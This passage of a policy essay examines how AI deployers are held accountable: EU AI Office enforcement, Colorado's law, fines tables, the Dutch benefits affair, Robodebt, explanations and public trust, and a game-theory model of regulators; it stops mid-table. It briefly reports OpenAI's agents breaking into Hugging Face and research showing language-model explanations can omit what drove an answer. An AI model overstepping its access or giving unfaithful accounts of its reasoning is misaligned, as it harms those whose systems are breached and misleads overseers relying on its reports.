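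So far, the Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), whose company represents such providers in the EU. He describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how many there were and how the companies had changed their security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

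The Office has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By late September it had about 40, according to a New York Times report summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The same report said the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell into a legal grey area, because the Act generally exempts tests that a company runs before releasing a model. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

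Independence is also a weak point. National authorities are legally required to act independently, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also promotes the European AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States. If the Commission were worried about the industry or trade, it could slow down a case without saying so.

### Colorado's attorney general

From January 2027, only Colorado's elected attorney general can enforce the state's AI law, SB 26-189, and each violation can cost a deployer up to $20,000, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Under the state's consumer protection law, each affected consumer can count as a separate violation, so an employer that failed to notify 500 applicants could face up to $10 million in penalties.

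An employer that failed to post a notice would probably pay nothing the first time, because it could easily post one within the 60-day grace period. The exception for knowing violations applies only if the state can prove what the employer knew. The legislature also budgeted for less than half of one full-time position to implement the law.

Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, points to a provision that could matter more than the fines. If a hiring tool discriminates, the employer and the software company are each liable for their share of the fault under existing discrimination law. They can no longer use a contract to shift liability for their own discrimination onto each other.

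Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, is independent of the companies he regulates but has his own political priorities. He said he would not enforce the state's original AI Act while its replacement was pending. His term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide how strictly to enforce the new law.

### Courts and legislatures

Courts are the most independent of these bodies, and they can order a deployer to produce evidence or stop using a system. But they can act only when someone brings a case, and a judge normally rules only on what the parties have argued. If a deployer settles with everyone who sues, a court might never rule on whether its system is legal.

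Legislatures can investigate a whole programme, as the Dutch and Australian cases below show. Political scientists distinguish "police-patrol" oversight, in which a body looks for problems itself, from "fire-alarm" oversight, in which it waits for others to report them. Legislators tend to prefer fire alarms because patrols are expensive, but fire alarms work poorly for AI because people often don't know that a system has judged them. Legislatures can also face legal limits. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared six legislative committees that oversee secret cyber operations and found that the laws giving them access to secret material often barred them from reviewing particular operations.

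### Private assessors inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's. *An update on independent evaluators*, the company's announcement, compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

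These assessors may know more about the companies than any regulator does. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", but thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. Anthropic's choice of an assessor willing to publish that criticism suggests that it wanted more than an endorsement.

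Bank examiners have more power than METR over the companies they examine. A bank cannot send its examiners away, and their agency can fine it or restrict its business. METR can only publish its criticism and hope that customers, investors or a government will act on it. The company under review also has some control over what readers learn. When METR reported in November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

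Under Bovens's definition, this can still be accountability, because a forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. But it is fragile, since the company can end it. It also covers only companies that develop the most advanced models and use them in their own work, and nobody has embedded assessors in the personnel departments of ordinary employers.

### When it pays to comply

A deployer that cares only about money will comply if

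*C* < *p* × *F* + *L*

where *C* is the cost of complying, *p* the chance that an oversight body detects and punishes a breach, *F* the penalty, and *L* the other losses the deployer expects from breaking the law, such as lost customers.

Under Local Law 144, one continuing violation can cost an employer at most $547,500 a year. The State Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems where the city's agency had found one. If *p* is roughly 1/17, the expected penalty is about $32,000. Ignoring *L*, an employer would comply if an audit cost $25,000 but not if it cost $40,000.

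This calculation is only an illustration. The fraction describes how well the agency spotted problems in companies it was already reviewing, all of which had published audits. The chance that it would notice an employer that had published nothing was surely lower. If that chance were one in a thousand, the expected penalty would be about $550. The expected penalty could also be higher than calculated, because the 17 were potential problems rather than proven violations, and the city might count a separate violation for each tool or applicant. The calculation also assumes the maximum fine for a whole year. At the lowest daily rate of $500, a one-in-17 chance of detection gives an expected penalty of about $10,700.

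The risk of a lawsuit over a bad audit can make complying more expensive than staying silent. Suppose the audit costs $25,000, and publishing it adds a 2% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $1 million. That adds an expected $20,000, so complying now costs $45,000, while silence still costs $32,000. *Null Compliance* describes the resulting strategy as deliberate ignorance, in which a company avoids learning, or letting others learn, what could be used against it. A higher fine, or legal protection for employers that publish honestly, would help counter this.

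Colorado's 60-day grace period also matters a lot in this formula because it brings *F* close to zero for a first breach that the deployer can correct, however good the attorney general is at finding breaches.

Under the AI Act, a bank with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for breaching Article 26. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the maximum fine would be an expected loss of €300,000. But the bank's lawyers will look at the fines authorities actually impose, which under existing law are usually far below the maximum.

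### What regulators have imposed so far

Most penalties against deployers have come from data protection, discrimination and consumer law.

| Date | Oversight body | Deployer and system | Sanction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Spanish data protection authority | Mercadona, facial recognition in supermarkets | €2.5 million | Mercadona paid, with a discount for doing so early |
| 2022 | Hungarian data protection authority | Budapest Bank, software that detected emotions in customers' calls | 250 million forints (about €700,000) | The bank also had to change its practice |
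| 2022–2024 | Italian, Greek, French and Dutch data protection authorities | Clearview AI, a face-search service for police | About €96 million in total | No public sign that Clearview has paid |
| May 2022 | UK Information Commissioner | Clearview AI | £7.5 million | A tribunal annulled the fine in 2023; a higher one reversed that ruling in 2025 |
| August 2023 | US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | iTutorGroup, software that rejected older applicants | $365,000 | Settled |
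| December 2023 | US Federal Trade Commission | Rite Aid, facial recognition in pharmacies | Five-year ban on using it, but no fine | Settled |
| July 2025 | Massachusetts attorney general | Earnest, a model for judging student loan applications | $2.5 million | Settled |
| September 2025 | Hamburg data protection authority | A financial company that did not properly explain automated credit card refusals | €492,000 | The company cooperated, which reduced the fine |

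The largest fines are the least likely to be collected. Clearview, which built its database from billions of photographs on the internet, has no EU office with a bank account that an authority could freeze. It has argued that European law does not apply to it. A British tribunal agreed at first, because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling and sent the case back to the lower one, more than three years after Clearview was fined.

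The sums companies paid were mostly modest. The Hamburg authority could in theory have imposed a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever was higher. Rite Aid paid no fine, but the ban may have mattered more than a fine, since it stopped the company from using a system that it had run in hundreds of shops and that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

The iTutorGroup case also shows how much detection depends on luck. The company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant found out by reapplying with a more recent date of birth, which got her an interview. Her test worked because the rule was a strict age cutoff, and it would not have exposed a model that gave older applicants slightly lower scores.

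### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays working parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From the mid-2000s, the tax administration treated small mistakes very harshly. A parent who had received €10,000 might have to repay all of it if she could not prove she had paid a few hundred euros of her own contribution.

From 2013 the administration used a model trained on past cases to give each application a risk score, and officials checked the applications with the highest scores. For some years the model used Dutch citizenship as a factor, so foreign parents were more likely to be checked. If an official found a mistake, the parent lost the whole benefit under the all-or-nothing rule. Fraud investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who had used the same childcare agency. The model was only part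 of the system that ruined these families, and removing it alone would have left the harshest rule in place.

Several oversight bodies had a chance to stop this. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 on more than 200 parents whose payments had stopped without good reason. He recommended compensation but could not order it. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, could have rejected the all-or-nothing rule but upheld it for years, until October 2019. By then two members of parliament and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws had made much of the story public. The data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful in 2020, after the administration had stopped using it.

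A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The resignation had little effect on ministers, because an election was already due in March. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, won it and led the next government. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data and €3.7 million for an illegal fraud blacklist, but both fines only moved money from one part of the state to another. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and tens of thousands have qualified, so taxpayers bore most of the cost.

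### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. From 2015, and on a large scale from 2016, the government compared the income people on benefits had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. Where it didn't know when they had earned the money, it spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed unemployment benefit for the other half. Her tax record showed A$26,000. The system spread this evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so it looked as if she had hidden income the whole time she was on benefits. The agency asked her to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, and demanded money back if she could not.

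Government lawyers warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law. In March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The ruling should have ended the scheme, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the agency neither appealed nor changed its method. A month later the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised how the scheme treated people but did not call it illegal. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later found that officials had set out to mislead the Ombudsman.

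Deanna Amato, helped by a legal aid service, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the case ended the scheme almost without a trial. The government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaging was not a legal basis for debts, and in November the government stopped relying on it alone. Days later it agreed to a court order declaring Amato's debt unlawful. By then the scheme had run for more than four years, and the government had demanded at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million.

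The state repaid the money and added A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action. In 2025 it agreed to pay A$475 million more. In its July 2023 report, the royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel". An official investigation found that two former department heads had breached the public service's code of conduct 25 times between them, but the code allowed no penalty for people who had already left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first refused to investigate the six people the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

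In both countries, a body or person made a correct finding early but either could not enforce it or issued it in an unpublished decision. Requiring tribunals to publish rulings against automated systems would cost very little and might have saved hundreds of thousands of Australians from false debts.

### Capture and lack of capacity

Giving oversight bodies more power may not help, because a regulator can come to serve the industry it is meant to control, a problem known as regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek out regulation and shape it to their advantage. AI companies have the means to do the same. They employ many of the people who understand the technology, they can hire a regulator's best staff, and they often own the only data that would show whether a system works.

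Companies can capture an oversight body without bribing anyone. When researchers at RAND and elsewhere interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in 2024, 15 described companies influencing which issues policymakers considered. An official who depends on a company for information may start to treat the company's problems as the most important ones. Private assessors face stronger pressure of this kind, because a company that dislikes their reports can decline to renew their access.

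A regulator that lacks capacity leaves much the same public record as a captured one, since both open few investigations and rely on what companies tell them. The evidence on the AI Office fits a shortage of people and legal tools better than capture, because the office began asking questions within weeks of getting its powers. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, has still called the office's enforcement "not on the level" he would like. A better test of the office's independence will come when it has to choose between fining a large American company and accepting a weak promise.

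More staff would help with both problems, because a regulator that can test a system itself depends less on the company's account. In November, researchers and civil society groups asked EU leaders for this kind of capacity in an open letter. They argued that the Act's most demanding rules rest on what providers declare about themselves (Uuk). The Omnibus lets the AI Office recover the full cost of enforcement from companies that break the rules, which may ease the shortage of money. Fines go into the general EU budget, so the Office has no reason to impose large ones to pay its staff.

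Outsiders can also watch the regulator. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and a seat in its negotiations with companies. The AI Act's Advisory Forum provides a small part of this. In November it elected two co-chairs, one from a digital rights organisation and one from an AI company. However, the forum only gives advice and has no right to see investigation files. If the AI Office decided not to investigate a company, the forum's members could not tell whether the Office lacked evidence or had yielded to pressure.

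For that reason, the duty to publish should extend to decisions not to investigate. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish the decisions that end an investigation, including a decision to close a case without finding a breach. It does not require the Office to publish its reasons for not opening one. If a national authority has asked it to act, the Office must give that authority its reasons within four months, but the public may never hear them. A captured regulator could therefore greatly benefit its industry by declining to investigate, without telling the public why.

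## What explanations of single systems can do for public trust

People who cannot tell whether a regulator is doing its job might prefer to judge an AI system themselves, using an explanation of how it works or why it gave a particular output. Much of the research on trust in AI assumes that deployers can win people's trust with such explanations. Knowles and Richards argue that explanations have no direct role in public trust and may even damage it.

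### The case for explanations

People are often more willing to trust something they understand. If a bank tells a customer which facts lowered her credit score, she can see that it considered her debts and not her surname. She may also notice a mistake, as the woman in Berlin whose bank mistook payments to her parents for loan repayments would if the bank mentioned the loan. She could also contest the refusal much more effectively if she knew the reasons.

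*The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019) connects these ideas to the model of trust based on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means having the skills to do a particular job. Benevolence is how much the trusted party seems to want to do good to the person trusting it. Integrity means following principles that this person finds acceptable. Later versions of the model add predictability. People decide whether to accept the risk, act, and then revise these judgements based on what happens.

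For a credit model, ability would mean predicting accurately who will repay. Benevolence would depend on whether the bank uses the predictions to lend sensibly or to find desperate customers it can overcharge. Integrity would mean following rules such as ignoring ethnicity. Toreini and colleagues argue that technologies for fairness, explainability, auditability and safety can affect these judgements at every stage, from collecting data to using the finished model.

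They also concede two points that weaken the case for explanations. People can usually judge benevolence and integrity only indirectly, through the organisation that develops or uses a system. And campaigns to raise trust in science by teaching the public more facts are "now widely discredited", because people weigh what experts tell them against their own values and experience.

Survey evidence supports this. In *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (2022), respondents' answers about benevolence and integrity formed one group and their answers about competence another. Explaining a model's calculations mostly helps people judge its competence. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) redefines benevolence as the purpose people created the system for, which avoids attributing intentions to software. But a bank's customer cannot learn that purpose from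 the calculations alone; she also has to know something about the bank.

### Where members of the public get stuck

Knowles and Richards accept, for the sake of argument, that the model describes how a person comes to trust an AI system. They object that members of the public cannot complete its steps.

Suppose a woman applies for 30 jobs in a month. Some employers score her with software, but she doesn't use it herself and doesn't know which employers do, so she cannot form a belief about any particular system. She also cannot learn from experience, because a rejection by software looks the same as a rejection by a person. If an employer told her about its tool, she would need to understand training data and error rates to judge it.

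Next, she is supposed to decide whether to accept the risks, but she does not know them. Knowles and Richards add that "risk" is too narrow a word here. Whether AI is good for society is a different sort of question from whether to rely on a colleague for one task.

Finally, she is supposed to act on her decision, but she can refuse the software only by giving up her chance at the job. Toreini and colleagues recognise this problem and describe "as if" trust, in which people who feel they have no alternative behave as though they trusted the technology. Knowles and Richards reply that if she applies either way, the model no longer explains why her beliefs matter. Her distrust also puts no pressure on employers, because she cannot go elsewhere.

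Even an expert who could refuse any AI tool she disliked would have too many systems to judge. For comparison, McDonald and Cranor estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) that an American internet user would need about 200 hours a year to read the policy of every website she visited. Judging an AI system takes longer than reading a policy. Knowles warns in Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest* that documents about AI could become another "terms and conditions-style consent mechanism" that nobody really reads.

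This argument from scale is a convincing objection to asking everyone to check every system, but a weaker objection to letting a person investigate the one that refused her a loan. A consumer group could also study a bank's explanation on behalf of thousands of customers, but those customers would then be relying on an institution, which is largely what Knowles and Richards recommend. An AI assistant could read the explanations for her too, though she would have to trust the assistant.

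Their stronger claim is that explaining AI to the public would reduce trust, because it implies that individuals need to understand each system and check it themselves. An airline would probably frighten passengers if it gave them the aircraft's maintenance records and asked them to check that it was safe. The claim is plausible, but it comes from their theory of how institutions earn trust, and they cite no experiment that tests it. According to Lancaster University's *Trust and trustworthiness are essential for AI systems*, they wrote in a later briefing that anyone introducing a measure to promote trust should test whether it works. Claims that a measure reduces trust should be tested too.

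### What experiments have found

*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined the results of 90 studies, chosen from 1,305. It found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much its users trusted it, which means explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract, but it is weak by the scale they use in the paper.

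The results also varied between studies by much more than chance would produce. Given the spread Atf and Lewis report, the correlation in a new setting could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.4. Their analysis cannot show that explanations caused the trust, and it focuses on systems other than generative AI.

Experiments are better at identifying causes. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people used an optimisation program to find the right settings for a virtual soft-boiled egg, and rated their trust in the program before and after receiving explanations. Trust scores rose significantly whether the explanations were rules, charts or text. Some of the increase may have come from practice. The participants could also see how their egg turned out, while a rejected job applicant never finds out whether she would have done the job well.

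Users need to know when to ignore a system, so higher trust does not necessarily help them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

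Explanations may help more if they are timed to the user's level of trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested giving people explanations that supported the AI's answer only when their trust was low, so that they would not dismiss good advice, and arguments against the answer when their trust was high. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% in experiments with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses.

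An older experiment does show that explanations can lower trust, but not that Knowles and Richards are right about the reason. In *How Much Information?*, René Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students in an online course whose software adjusted the grades they gave each other. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the software less, unless it explained how it had adjusted the grade. When it also showed them the original grades, this benefit disappeared. They may have felt overloaded, or the original grades may have given them something to dispute.

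A project in Vienna, described by Atf and Lewis, is more relevant to the dispute about institutions. Residents helped create a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. They appreciated the detailed explanations of its methods, but they trusted it mainly because researchers had made it rather than a for-profit company. This suggests that people care who is behind a system, although trusting researchers differs from trusting a regulator.

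All of these participants knew they were dealing with a particular system, so the experiments provide little evidence about trust in the many systems people never notice. Raising trust is also the wrong goal for a bad system. If a bank's explanation reveals that the bank marks people down for living in a poor neighbourhood, the explanation has worked well when customers trust the bank less.

### Aircraft and medicines

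John Richards compares AI to food, aviation and medicines. He told Lancaster University that people seldom worry about these because they trust that "there is a system which regulates these things" and punishes breaches. The comparison shows that people can accept a technology without understanding it, but not that regulators are the reason, since airliners also have a long safety record that everyone can see.

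Aviation's failures are also much easier to notice than a hiring tool's. A crash leads to an investigation, while a qualified applicant may never suspect that software wrongly rejected them. Passengers, pilots and airlines all want the plane to land safely, but employers and applicants don't always want the same thing, so a hiring tool can work exactly as the employer intended and still be unfair.

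Regulators approve aircraft designs and medicines before companies can sell them. Once the AI Act's rules for hiring tools apply, most providers will assess their own products. A rejected applicant therefore has less reason to trust the tool than a passenger has to trust the aircraft, even if she has never thought about who regulates either.

Medicine also relies on explanations. Patients get a leaflet listing the side effects, and a doctor should explain a treatment's risks so that they can refuse it. Pilots need explanations even if passengers do not. Boeing's 737 MAX had a program that could push the aircraft's nose down, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The US regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing and did not fully understand the program. Passengers had trusted the system of regulation in the way Richards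 describes, but in this case it did not protect them.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Explanations can be worth requiring even if they never increase trust, because people need them to hold deployers to account. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had automatically judged her unable to afford it.

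CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm challenged the order, citing trade secrets. It had given her a score and said that it weighted certain social and demographic data equally. Oddly, this information suggested that her credit was very good. In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the firm had broken the GDPR. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, considered the explanation sufficient, although the firm had added nothing to it. CK sued again, and the case reached the EU's highest court.

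The Court held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of an automated decision about them. The right's main purpose is to let them express their view and contest the decision. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex they are, clearly enough for people to understand which of their data it used and how.

The Court suggested that saying how far different data would have changed the result might be enough of an explanation. A bank could tell the Berlin applicant, for example, that it would have approved her loan if its records had not shown monthly repayments on another loan, and she would then know what to dispute. Handing over the algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either.

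A company that withholds information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much of it the person asking for it may see. Austria could not keep its general rule of denying access whenever access would reveal a trade secret.

A court-appointed expert had concluded that CK needed the formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated in the same way over a year. She could not check whether the explanation was true without that list. The Court did not give her a right to all this, but under its rule on protected information, an authority or judge can examine other people's data even when she cannot. The explanation was of little use to CK unless such an institution could check it.

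The ruling also creates a problem for deployers that use language models to make decisions. These models can fluently explain any answer, but Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that the explanation may leave out what influenced the answer. A bank that simply asks its model to justify a refusal may therefore not be describing the procedure it "actually applied".

### Article 86 of the AI Act

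*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt how much the GDPR right achieves, partly because it covers only decisions that companies base solely on automated processing. Even after the SCHUFA judgment, the right may not cover a decision by a bank employee who seriously weighs a score against other evidence. Article 86 of the AI Act would cover that decision. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, points out that the article applies only where the GDPR provides no right to an explanation.

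| | GDPR, as the Court interpreted it in 2025 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly serious effects | Those based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person decides |
| Who must explain | Whoever decides why and how to process the data, possibly a scoring company | The deployer |
| What the person learns | The procedure and principles actually applied, and which of her data the company used | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
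| Limits | An authority or court weighs trade secrets and other people's data | Exceptions in EU or national law |

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the decision must affect the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She does not have to prove the harm first. A bank might tell her that the software produced a risk score, that an employee gave it roughly the same weight as her payslips, and that her short employment history counted against her. Article 86 does not expressly require the bank to say what would have changed the result.

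It is unclear whether anyone can use this right, set out in Article 86, yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk until December 2027, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act became generally applicable in August 2026. A rejected applicant could therefore argue that she already has the right. A deployer could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, and that argument is probably stronger.

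Other countries entitle people to less information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that India's data protection law entitles a person to a summary of her data and of how an organisation processes it, but not to any information about a decision.

### Explanations for subjects, users and auditors

Knowles and colleagues report that people subject to a system's decisions care less about how it works than about why it reached a decision. A rejected borrower needs reasons she can check against her own life, and she needs to know what she could change or challenge. She may also want to know why the bank thought it fair to use a particular fact. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue for this last kind of answer, a justification. A bank can accurately explain that it marked her down for her postcode without justifying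 its use of postcodes.

The bank's loan reviewer is a user, and she needs to know when the software is likely to be wrong. A persuasive paragraph in favour of each recommendation could make her job harder, given what Kim and colleagues found about wrong answers. She has two minutes for each file, so a warning that the software often misreads transfers abroad, and a link to the bank statement, would probably help her more.

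Auditors need far more. Knowles and Richards insist that a system should have no part in making decisions if nobody can explain to experts how it reaches them. Auditors also need to know what the deployer tested, what it found, and who decided the results were good enough.

Even truthful explanations to individuals cannot replace this work. Suppose an employer tells each of 200 rejected applicants that a gap in their employment lowered their score. Each explanation sounds reasonable. Only someone who can see all 200 would notice that 150 went to women, and would think to ask whether the gaps were relevant to the job.

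### Which claim about institutions survives

Users trust systems slightly more, on average, when they can get explanations, and nobody has shown that the public reacts differently. The claim that explanations have no direct role in public trust is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. The prediction that public explanations erode trust remains a hypothesis.

It is also unclear whether institutions produce trust at all. Toreini and colleagues cite Graham Dietz and Deanne Den Hartog, two management researchers who classify deterrence-based trust as a form of distrust. Knowles and Richards can accept this classification because they already separate trust in the rules from trust in the companies the rules restrain.

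Explanations of single systems cannot give people good grounds for trusting AI in general, because nobody has time to assess every system and most people cannot verify even one explanation. Someone with access and authority has to assess the systems and verify the explanations for them. That person will also need explanations, as well as complaints from people like CK, who had good reason to think the explanation she received was false.

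## How visible oversight can create trust, warranted or not

If experts have to check AI systems on the public's behalf, people still need some way to tell that the experts are doing so. Few people ever meet an auditor or read an enforcement decision. Knowles and Richards use sociological research on institutions to explain how people still come to trust or distrust this system of oversight.

### Signs, norms and power

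Their model starts from the British sociologist Anthony Giddens's theory of structuration. In this theory, an institution such as medicine lasts because people keep acting on its rules, which in turn shape what people do. Giddens describes three structures that hold an institution together: signification, legitimation and domination.

Signification is a shared language of signs, such as the white coat that marks someone in a hospital as a doctor. Legitimation consists of norms, which stay credible only if people who break them face sanctions. Domination here means the power to act, which includes control over material things, such as a budget or a laboratory, and authority over people, such as the right to suspend a doctor.

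A patient can trust a surgeon she has never met because the surgeon's coat indicates training, the training includes norms, and a licensing board can remove a surgeon who violates them. If surgeons who harmed patients kept their licences, patients would have less reason to trust the coat. On this theory, trust is also stronger when other parts of the system limit the powerful than when everyone has to rely on their goodwill.

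In 2021, Knowles and Richards found all three structures underdeveloped for AI. There was no agreement on how to tell whether a hiring tool was trustworthy. Companies and governments had published many ethical principles but little guidance on applying them, and the public had seen few sanctions. The public also started from a "trust deficit", after decades of stories about machines escaping human control and years of marketing that presented AI as magic. In hearings on Facebook, members of the US Congress showed how little they knew about the technology they were supposed to regulate. The EU's AI Act has since set norms and introduced large fines, although most of its rules for deployers do not apply yet.

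### Facework

Most people see these structures only through the behaviour of those who represent them. The sociologist Erving Goffman used "face" for the image a person claims in front of others, and "facework" for acting consistently with it. Giddens adapted "facework" to describe how meeting a representative, such as a family doctor, can build trust in a whole system. Kroeger (2017), in *Facework*, complained that researchers had confused the two meanings and proposed a formal definition, in which representatives visibly use the system's rules and resources to signal trustworthiness, so that trust in them becomes trust in the system.

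Suppose a job applicant asks a labour inspector about an employer's scoring tool. The inspector could reply that she knows the managers and they are decent people, but the applicant would then have only her word. She would give the applicant a reason to trust the system by explaining that the employer must keep records, that she has examined them, and that she can order the employer to stop using the tool.

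For AI, the representatives include legislators, regulators, and the companies that build and use the systems. They also send signals unintentionally. When one of the State Comptroller's testers made a complaint to the New York hotline, the operator referred it back to the employer. An ordinary applicant given that response would have concluded that nobody was enforcing the law.

Knowles and Richards list conduct that they expect to build or erode trust:

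| Structure | Builds trust | Erodes trust |
|---|---|---|
| Domination (power) | Stressing human control over AI; mentioning that outside auditors examine its documentation | Making grand promises about future AI; giving the public technical explanations |
| Legitimation (norms) | Announcing that a harmful system has gone; displaying a certificate and describing how rigorous the test was | Hiding harmful systems; letting every organisation certify itself |
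| Signification (signs) | Defining "trustworthy AI" and relating the definition to public concerns | Giving purely technical reasons for trust; dwelling on inconsistent interpretations of fairness |

These are predictions from theory, and some are doubtful. An announcement that a regulator has stopped a harmful system could reassure people about the regulator or alarm them about AI. Carnegie Council's *If “trust is a must,” three practical things that AI regulators need* (2022) supports the optimistic prediction, reporting that people trust governance most when they can see regulators punish organisations and publish breaches. It also recommends that regulators appear in public under their own names. But Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, report that when Britain tried to increase trust by requiring detailed annual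 reports to Parliament on animal experiments, public mistrust of scientists and drug companies seemingly grew.

The entry on fairness is more troubling, because experts disagree about what fairness requires. If two groups of borrowers repay loans at different rates, a credit model generally cannot make equally reliable predictions for both groups and also wrongly refuse good borrowers equally often in each. A regulator who admits this is being honest, yet the table lists such an admission as eroding trust. Knowles and Richards want the field to settle on shared definitions first, which would reduce the problem. Until then, a regulator could win trust by keeping quiet about a choice that the public might want to debate.

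The model also depends on the assumption that confidence in oversight carries over to AI. *Conditional Values* (2026) cautions that trust in regulators, trust in technology companies and trust in an AI system's competence are not interchangeable. For example, someone could trust the regulator and still think the AI system was bad at judging people.

### Documentation and precedents

Facework needs to refer to something real, and Knowles and Richards propose documentation for this purpose. Developers already write "factsheets" on a system's training data, tests and intended uses, mostly for their own staff and customers. Richards has worked on these at IBM, so he has a professional interest in the idea. He and Knowles want versions for outside auditors, with standard statistical evidence on matters such as fairness, and suggest designing them with future regulators.

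Other researchers have compared this documentation to nutrition labels. Knowles and Richards doubt that members of the public could use it that way. They think it is enough for people to know that the documents exist and that someone with the skill to understand them also has the authority to act.

The documents must cover more than the software. A declaration about an AI component is like a specification for a computer chip, which helps a manufacturer decide whether the chip suits its product. But an employer might correct for a biased component, or use an unbiased one in an unfair hiring process. Applicants care about the whole process, so an auditor needs the employer's documents as well as the provider's.

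Auditors also need a consistent standard for judging what they read. Knowles and Richards propose "something akin to case law", a collection of decisions on whether particular systems were trustworthy. If a regulator rejected a hiring tool because it marked applicants down for gaps in their employment, the next provider would have to document how its own tool treats such gaps, and the auditor would know to ask about them. Until there are enough real decisions, experts could write hypothetical cases. Lawsuits by the public would add more cases.

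This makes publication essential. The unpublished 2017 ruling against Robodebt, for example, set no useful precedent.

### Why a regulator would enforce the rules

A regulator may have good documents and strong powers and still do nothing. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when people copy whoever is doing better. The model has populations of users, creators of AI systems, and regulators. In each game, a user decides whether to trust and use a system, a creator decides whether to follow the safety rules, and a regulator decides whether to enforce them.

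A user benefits more from a safe system than from an unsafe one, which may do net harm. A creator earns money from sales, pays *s* to make its system safe, and loses *u* if a regulator punishes it. A regulator receives funding *B* when people use AI. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which builds on this model, explains that this funding could come from taxes on AI sales or from governments that invest more in regulation as use grows. Enforcement costs the regulator *c*, and punishing a creator costs it a further *v*. The government may pay it a reward *R* for catching an unsafe creator.

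The table shows what creators and regulators earn when the user trusts the system.

| Creator | Regulator | Creator earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|
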